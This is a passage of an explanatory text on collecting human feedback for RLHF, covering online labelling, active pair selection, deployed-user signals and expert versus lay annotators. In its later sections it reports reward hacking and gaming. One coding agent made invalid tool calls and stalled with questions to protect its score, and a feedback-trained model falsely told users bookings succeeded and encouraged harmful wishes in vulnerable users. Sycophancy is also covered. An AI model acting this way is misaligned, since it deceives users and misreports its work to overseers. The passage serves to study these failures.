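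Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked better still. Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the instruction-tuned model was the most reliable approach. Policies trained from the previous round's policy didn't recover from earlier over-optimization, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

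### Labels collected during training

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected labels while training was still running. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and annotators chose the best of four outputs. The required number of labels before training episode $n$, where an episode is one prompt and one output, was

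$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\Big[1 - \Big(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training, $N$ is the final total, and $N_\pi$ is the number of episodes, which was 2 million. Halfway through training, $n/N_\pi$ is one half and the expression in square brackets is $1 - 1/4 = 3/4$, so three quarters of the additional labels are due. A quarter of the way through, 44% are due. The schedule worked as follows:

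1. Collect $N_0$ labels on the original model's outputs and train a reward model.
2. Start reinforcement learning, and pause whenever there are fewer than $l(n)$ labels.
3. Send the annotators more of the current policy's outputs whenever the total number of requests falls below $l(n) + 1{,}000$.
4. Retrain the reward model 19 times, at evenly spaced values of $l(n)$, each time from scratch on all the labels so far.

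Because the retrainings follow the label count, about half of them fall in the first 29% of training.

The researchers compared this with an offline version, in which people labelled only the original model's outputs. When each version was trained on 60,000 labels, judges preferred the online version's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues warn that results varied considerably between training runs. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, the two versions did about equally well with only 5,000 labels, so one batch of labels can be enough when the model has little to learn.

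Fresh labels didn't correct the annotators' own habits. The online model learned to copy whole sentences, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy. Collecting labels continuously made quality control harder, so the team noticed problems too late. By the time it identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels could already be in the reward model. A bug in any part of the system also stopped the rest.

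They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and keeping the reward model fixed between batches.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues followed a schedule of this kind. Crowd workers talked to a 52-billion-parameter model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The team trained the best policy it could, had the workers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the earlier ones, and then trained a new reward model and policy. The cycle repeated about once a week for five weeks and produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, so the team kept several versions in use at once.

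A controlled test compared policies trained on two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only judgments of the initial model's answers. The other was divided equally among judgments of that model's answers, of answers selected by an early reward model, and of answers from the weekly updated models. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Because the datasets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain this preference, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, since two thirds of the mixture came from elsewhere. The workforce also changed during the project, and its judgments probably improved.

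The judgments also became harder with each round, because the difference between two answers is harder to see as both improve. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for the initial model's answers, 70% for the selected answers and 67% for answers from the weekly updates.

For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with RLHF. Before training each new version, it gathered comparisons of answers from the previous one. Up to the fourth version, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one its reward model scored highest, and trained the model to imitate it. After that, it added PPO.

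The third version learned only from the second version's answers, and became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by training later versions on the best answers from all earlier ones. It also included the previous model's answers in the next round of annotation, so it could compare versions at no extra cost.

Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version won more than 60% of the time. The margin was smaller with human raters, who preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, so ChatGPT won almost as often. Meta didn't test training on the same number of comparisons collected in a single batch, so its results don't show how much of the progress came from repeating the cycle.

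### The formal version and its case for exploration

Researchers study these schedules under the name iterative preference learning. In round $t$, the developer fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far, finds the best policy for it, and collects $m$ new comparisons:

$$\hat r_t = \arg\min_r \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r;\mathcal{D}_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_t = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r_t] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

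$$\mathcal{D}_t = \mathcal{D}_{t-1} \cup \{m \text{ new comparisons}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{t-1}$, and $\beta$ is again the penalty on drift. Direct preference optimization replaces the first two steps with a single one. The usual measure of success is regret, the total quality lost over all rounds compared with always using the best policy.

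Taking new answers only from $\pi_t$ can leave good answers undiscovered. Suppose the policy gives an excellent kind of answer once in 10,000 draws. If annotators see two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, they have only an 18% chance of seeing even one answer of that kind. If the reward model scores such answers too low, training makes them even rarer.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) treats exploration as choosing the comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about rewards. Several earlier methods rely on optimism, which treats answers of uncertain quality as good until feedback shows otherwise. Training makes the good ones more common, while annotators reject the bad ones, which reduces the uncertainty. The 2025 paper chooses answers differently and proves that regret grows at most polynomially with every parameter of the problem,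 avoiding the exponential growth that would make the guarantee useless in practice. The theory justifies showing annotators some unusual answers, but most unusual text is bad, so the developer also has to limit how much of it they read.

Exploration has also worked on real language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the reward model and policy as choices arrived, and used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which comparisons to request. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their Gemma models matched offline training on 200,000. This tenfold saving in labels reflects both the use of fresh labels and the selection of comparisons. The team expects a thousandfold saving at a million labels, based on extrapolation.

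### Which outputs to send to annotators

A simpler approach is to choose the pairs whose outcomes are hardest for the model to predict. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which gives 28 possible pairs. They ranked the pairs by the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, which direct preference optimization provides before anyone labels the pairs.

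Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps improved the model more than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest gaps improved it less. The model predicted the winner correctly only about 55% of the time on pairs with small gaps, so the labels gave it new information. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, the model trained on small-gap pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then got worse.

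Yang and colleagues also tried dividing the prompts unevenly among the rounds. As judged by GPT-4, the final model beat reference answers 13.5% of the time when most of the prompts came early, 13.1% when the rounds were equal and 12.1% when most came late. Their simulated annotator slightly favoured the model trained in equal rounds, so the evidence is mainly against leaving most of the labelling until the end.

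Simulated annotators make close pairs look more useful than they may be in practice, because they don't tire and they label close pairs as easily as clear ones. People take longer over close pairs and disagree more, so each label is weaker evidence of which answer is better. The best pairs to label are probably those where the model is unsure but people would not be. A small gap in implied reward doesn't distinguish these pairs from real ties.

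Later studies disagree about how much selection helps. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) supports asking about near-ties, with a mathematical guarantee on the number of labels needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each answer's quality and of how uncertain that estimate is, and matches or beats earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain over random pairs in four models with up to 7 billion parameters, even with GPT-5 models as judges. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long.

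That negative result contradicts Yang and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because Oh and colleagues first chose the prompts with the least predictable answers, but then took the pairs with the largest gaps in implied reward, which had done worse than random selection in the 2024 study. Their method did help the weakest model, Gemma-2B, avoid occasional collapses in general ability. Random selection is still a sensible default, and any other selection rule should beat it on the developer's own model before being used to choose what annotators see.

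### A vendor contract as a cycle

Most developers buy human comparisons from a company that recruits and manages annotators, so their rounds have to fit a delivery schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract with a six-week delivery period:

1. The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle difficult cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, they have to reserve annotators weeks ahead.
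2. In the first weeks, annotators compare answers from the developer's model and the vendor delivers the results in weekly batches. These weeks are mainly for calibration. The developer looks for misunderstandings, and the two sides refine the task.
3. The developer trains on the later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model.
4. After the last delivery, the developer continues to experiment with the full dataset.

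Developers usually discard a larger share of early batches because of quality problems. The advice to collect more labels in early rounds doesn't account for this, because Yang and colleagues' simulated annotator was as reliable in the first round as in the last. A team with new annotators would do better to keep the calibration batches small and collect most of its labels in the first rounds after calibration.

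The training system has to be ready before the first annotations arrive. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer whose training falls behind often can't postpone the annotation work. Annotators then keep judging answers from a model that the team no longer trusts, and the data may be out of date before anyone uses it.

### How long feedback stays useful

Old comparisons lose value gradually. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all of them, and Bai and colleagues also mixed old with new. A comparison of two answers that the policy no longer produces can still train a reward model to favor accuracy. It is less useful for training the reward model to choose between two good answers of a kind that the policy began producing only later.

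Example answers written by people stay useful longer. According to Lambert, they don't need to be on-policy, because the developer trains the base model on them directly and doesn't need to contrast them with the model's own outputs. The same reasoning suggests that the corrected text in an edit should stay useful as long as it's better than what the model writes, even after the original text has become a poor example of the model's mistakes.

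The experiments on repeated rounds used comparisons, so how long other kinds of detailed feedback stay useful can also only be inferred. A mark on a false sentence or a faulty step should become less useful once the model stops making that error. A critique that says only that the third paragraph is confusing has the same weakness. If the critique explains that leaves contain yellow pigment all summer, it applies to any later answer on the subject, and a developer can turn it into a reusable rubric criterion.

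More detail therefore doesn't by itself make feedback useful for longer. That probably depends on whether the feedback describes one output or states something that also applies to future outputs. If so, a developer could collect example answers and grading criteria before the weekly cycle begins, and reserve the annotators' time during the cycle for judging the current model.

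## Learning from the users of a deployed product

Once a product is in use, its users become another source of on-policy feedback. They react to the current model all day, and the developer doesn't have to pay them. Some of their signals are explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a heart emoji or a written complaint. Others are implicit, and the developer has to infer an opinion from behavior such as keeping a suggested edit, rephrasing a request, continuing the conversation or leaving. Almost every signal of either kind has more than one possible explanation.

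| Signal | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The reply was good | The conversation was ending pleasantly |
| Suggested edit still in the code a day later | The edit works | Nobody has found the bug yet |
| Corrective follow-up | The reply missed something | The original request left it out |
| Thanks | The task succeeded | The user was polite, or couldn't see the result |
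| Another message | The user is enjoying the conversation | The problem still isn't solved |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |

Explicit signals are also scarce, and they come only from people who choose to click. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also used a language model to classify the sentiment of the developers' follow-up messages. This method detected a reaction on about 8% of turns, and about seven in eight of those reactions were negative. When the researchers checked a sample in context, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels but only 69% of the positive ones.

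Praise is rare in general-purpose chat too. *WildChat* is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from it and classified 1% as positive. Of the neutral ones, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, so they provide little evidence of that answer's quality.

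Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found much more feedback because they also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing detail. By that standard, more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Some of the praise was for answering requests that the models should have refused.

The complaints were also hard to use. For replies that users had criticised, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write two new answers, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the first reply and the complaint. A reward model rated the second answer higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when it didn't. Training on answers written with the complaint helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex requests. One likely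 reason is that many complaints add a requirement that the first request may not have mentioned, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?"

Some methods try to get more detailed feedback from what users already do. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies self-distillation to users' follow-up messages. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. To turn the complaint into feedback on every token, the method recalculates each token's probability with the complaint included in the context, then reinforces the tokens that became more likely and discourages the rest. In writing and coding tools, users' corrections show where the faults were, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) penalises a model according to how much the user had to change. But *Feedback by Design* (2026)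 points out that most research treats feedback as labels attached to turns, without asking why users so seldom give detail.

### Heart emojis as a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's AI chatbot partly on the "love" reactions (heart emojis) that users can attach to its replies. They chose love reactions partly because these correlated with later use. Users whose rate of love reactions was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both give more love reactions and come back more often.

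About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The team built a dataset of a million replies in which it raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

where $u(x,y)$ is the model's score for reply $y$ in conversation $x$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't. This loss counts every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most of those users expressed no opinion at all.

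The reward model is also never trained on two replies to the same message, so it could learn which kinds of conversations get hearts rather than which replies are good. To test this, the researchers kept only one answer from each pair in a public dataset of comparisons. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs. However, the labels still came from careful comparisons, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of noise in real reactions.

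Before using the reward model in training, Han and colleagues checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The average score it gave each version's responses to a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from users when that version went live. None of those versions had been trained on hearts, so the correlation shows that the score was a good predictor before any model was trained to raise it.

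They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness, based on paid annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, and safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. An A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions, compared the three models on at least a million prompts each.

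| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to about 19%, and is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent when one user can send many. The team describes the largest fall in helpfulness as 16%, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so the percentage means little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the version without hearts about 56% of the time.

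The "bye" column reflects a side effect of training on hearts. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the reward model scored farewells highly. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row. A heart-trained model also answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

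But farewells can explain only a little of the 28% gain. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so two more of them per hundred messages would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

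### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Another team at Meta used its users' reactions more cautiously. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, and deployed eight more by April 2025. Each cycle after the launch had five stages:

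1. The team samples conversations with the latest model, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. No single character may supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Paid annotators read these conversations, or chat with the characters themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some poor replies.
3. The team trains its main reward models on the annotators' comparisons. It also trains smaller models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether they will give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes.
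4. A new chat model learns to imitate high-scoring replies, goes through a short round of direct preference optimization for urgent fixes, and then trains by reinforcement learning against a reward model built on the comparisons.
5. Versions that pass the internal checks go into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each side.

Users therefore supply the conversations and the final test, while annotators supply most of the reward. The test uses two measures of engagement:

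$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ was active in period $d$ of the test and 0 otherwise, $|D|$ is the number of periods, $S_i$ is the user's total activity, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user was active at all. Breadth measures how regularly people use the product, and depth measures how much active users use it. A version that attracts many casual users can lower depth even if nobody uses the product less.

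Seven of the eight deployed versions beat the baseline on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. New features account for some of the progress. For example, letting users request images added 1.7% to breadth in version 9. Nie and colleagues also say that model updates don't explain all of the product's cumulative growth.

Recent data helped. The team trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on comparisons up to November 2024 picked the annotators' choice in 54.6% of the next batch of live chats, barely better than guessing. After training that included the new batch, the figure was 66.9%.

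Version 12 was the failure, raising breadth by 0.05% but lowering depth by 2.9%. On user traffic, the reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, from staff and contractors, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues blame over-optimization, meaning that the new version had fitted the kind of conversation the reward model was trained on without improving more generally. Emoji use had also jumped around this time.

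The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for about 60% with a ceiling of 65%. One failure is weak evidence for an exact ceiling, and the same paper gives 70% elsewhere. The internal win rate was the clearer warning, because it was below 50%, which meant that the reward model preferred the old version there.

Such habits can also grow without a flawed reward. In another experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, yet the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A developer that trains on conversations from its own product is therefore training on the previous model's habits as well as the users' reactions.

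### Why the team didn't train directly on thumbs

The models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still decided against using them as rewards for reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

- Users seldom rate a clarifying question, and react later to the final answer. A model of thumbs therefore prefers a long answer to a useful question.
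- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Training on them can produce sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, a problem OpenAI had already found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can do well by recognizing the use, without judging the reply.
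- The user's mood in earlier turns affects the reaction to the latest one.

The chatbot trained on hearts had shown the first two biases when it said goodbye and left out follow-up questions. Paid comparisons avoid most of this bias because both replies continue the same conversation, with the same stage, subject and mood. Nie and colleagues used the predicted thumbs and continuations as extra scores for choosing which replies the model should imitate. This limits the harm from bias because the scores can only select among replies that a model has already written.

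### Engagement is not the same as benefit

The target was engagement, and better reward models would not have changed that. Someone who talks to an AI character late every night raises both the breadth and depth of engagement, whether the conversations ease their loneliness or deepen it. Nie and colleagues don't measure whether users were better off, though they do report gains in other qualities. For example, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8.

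Users can also rate riskier conversations more highly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, used AI classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models to look for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The classifiers found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Most often, the assistant validated what the user already believed, including stories of persecution and surveillance. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential favourably, at least in the short term. The classifiers measured potential for harm, and confirmed harm was rarer.

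In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users couldn't see the error. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage harmful wishes in users who rewarded that, while behaving normally with everyone else. This happened even when those users made up only 2% of the total. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent, which probably made them easier to identify than real people would be.

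### Accepted and surviving edits at Cursor

Programming tools can record what people do with the model's work as well as what they think of it. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Every suggestion on screen gets an answer, so the signal doesn't depend on a talkative minority. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

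$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The standard update uses suggestions made by the current version of the model to estimate how to change it, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can calculate the next step. Releasing a version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted less often.

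*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which carries out longer tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and deploys it, and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

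Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained one. Suppose the model succeeds at some kind of task one time in five, and the reward is 1 for success and -1 for failure. A real attempt averages -0.6, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as negative examples.

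In the second, subtler exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not lower its score, and it edited less and less. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, but hasn't published the new formula.

Meta's signals discouraged clarifying questions and Cursor's encouraged too many, in both cases because of the value that the reward gave to a turn with no verdict. At Meta, a question was scored like a failure because it didn't earn a heart, while at Cursor, asking a question let the model avoid the penalty for bad code.

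Jackson and colleagues argue that models can't cheat as easily in real use, because people trying to finish their work complain when the model stops helping. This protects against faults that users notice, but an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for months and count as a success the whole time. A surviving edit or an annoyed reply also doesn't show where the model went wrong. Cursor later addressed this problem with text hints in Composer 2.5.

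### Small models that learn overnight

When no engineers are monitoring the training, a few misread user reactions can do lasting damage. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations, most lasting from two weeks to a year. In each, a small model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Most runs used a simulated online shop and a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which scored about 13 out of 100 before training.

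| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself | 27 | – |
| The model, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
| A separate model that scored the user's reaction | 23 | – |
| The same, but only if the reaction was a clear verdict | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then got worse. The separate reader in the fourth row did well in two of its five runs. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night because the reader had counted it as a success when shoppers politely gave up. In one case, it gave full marks when the model bought nothing and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving.

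Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1% of polite complaints and surrenders for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of the work they learned from was successful. This reader accepted only about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as were accepted in the true-outcome runs. Having so few attempts to learn from may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this by limiting the true-outcome runs to the same number.

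The first night gives the clearest evidence that bad lessons cause collapse, since every run started from about the same level. Across all versions of the reader, seven of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted any attempt. However, the skill was very simple, and subtler skills may be learned and lost more slowly. Training mostly taught the model to complete a purchase, which it did on 19% of test tasks beforehand and 99% after two weeks with the true outcome. Its choice of products didn't improve.

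In a second setting, the model worked in customer service, and the simulated customers couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order. Their thanks were sincere and the reader interpreted them correctly, yet 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures. After training on this feedback, a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Bad feedback wasn't the only cause, because training on true outcomes also lowered the score, to 13%. With true outcomes, about three quarters of the successes came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at other work.

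All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the stricter reader's guidelines after seeing cases of users politely giving up that the earlier reader had misjudged. Those details don't much affect the advice that follows from the customer-service runs, which is to learn from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and to add verified outcomes elsewhere. A programmer can run the code before keeping it, but someone who thanks a chatbot for medical advice usually has no comparable test.

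## Expert and lay judges compared

In annotation, an expert may be someone who knows the subject, someone trained in the developer's guidelines, or the person the answer is for. When a chatbot gives medical advice, a physician can say whether a dose is safe, which the patient can only take on trust. A trained annotator can say whether the answer follows the developer's rules on disclaimers, which the physician may never have read. The patient can say whether the answer dealt with what worried them, and knows better than the physician whether it was clear.

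Expert and lay judgments can differ widely. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), physicians rated physician-written answers 5.0 on all three measures, while patients rated the same answers between 2.1 and 2.5. The physicians' scores didn't vary, and the study used these answers as its baseline, so the perfect score may be partly due to its design. The patients' scores are more informative because they suggest that an answer doctors approve of can still serve patients badly.

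Experts don't always use their knowledge when they choose between answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that clinicians' preferences didn't reliably track clinical safety and could favour persuasive or well-presented answers over safer, more cautious ones. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is dangerous should ask clinicians that question directly.

### When disagreement counts as error

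If two annotators disagree about an answer, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may simply want different things. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the role the developer gives them, and describes three roles:

- As an extension of the developer, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to review. The developer can overrule any label, and an annotator who keeps disagreeing with it is doing the job badly. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, and used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators.
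- As evidence, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't know. This may be a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive.
- As an authority, annotators have a right to decide, much like a small legislature. Their judgments count because of who they are, so they have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has to accept their decisions even when it disagrees.

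The table applies these roles to Coyne's examples.

| Question | Role | Suitable judges | What a split between them means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dose correct? | Evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong |
| Is this word offensive? | Evidence of opinion | A representative sample | The community is divided |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People trained in the guidelines | The guidelines are unclear, or someone misapplied them |
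| Should the model take sides in a political dispute? | Authority | A random or representative group | A fair procedure has to settle it |

For questions of fact, a majority vote can correct individual errors, but only if each judge is right more often than not. If judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further. This is the basic argument for using subject experts on questions that most people get wrong. The argument doesn't apply to questions of opinion. If 30% of a representative sample finds a word offensive, that percentage is what the developer wanted to learn, and a majority vote would discard it.

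Combining the roles carelessly can leave a developer without the judgments it wanted. If it wants the public's view of what is offensive but removes annotators who disagree with its own labels, it ends up with its own view and may present it as the public's. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whose standard of harm to apply. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low.

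Coyne recommends collecting judgments of different qualities separately, with judges and rules suited to each. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy should count relative to, say, tone. Coyne replies that this decision can go to the developer, to people with relevant knowledge or to a representative group. That makes the choice explicit but leaves open which of the three should make it.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

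MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, allows a direct test of whether experts judge differently from crowdworkers. As *ResponseRank* describes, two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged each pair of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the winner in about 39% of the pairs, leaving out those where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference.

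*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares experts with crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so the comparison focuses on the 2,885 pairs where members of each group agreed with one another. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

Expertise may not explain the 9.2% disagreement in MultiPref. If experts and crowdworkers judged in exactly the same way, and each person had an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer, the two groups would still choose opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Jha also found a similar rate in MT-Bench, a smaller dataset judged by the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts rather than crowdworkers. Those two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases. Reassigning MultiPref's four judges to the two groups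 at random would show how much of the 9.2% is ordinary variation, but Jha doesn't report such a test.

The evidence is better for a difference in how often three AI judges agreed with each group. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that the AI judges may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but hasn't tested this.

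Experts and lay judges ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order, because most of their differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change at least one model's position 86% of the time. Jha also expects the differences to affect reward models, but didn't train any. The effect on reward models should be large only if experts consistently favour different qualities than lay judges do, since noise would mostly average out.

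### Readers of AI-written prose

Literary writing provides clearer evidence of a consistent difference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The models first worked from the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

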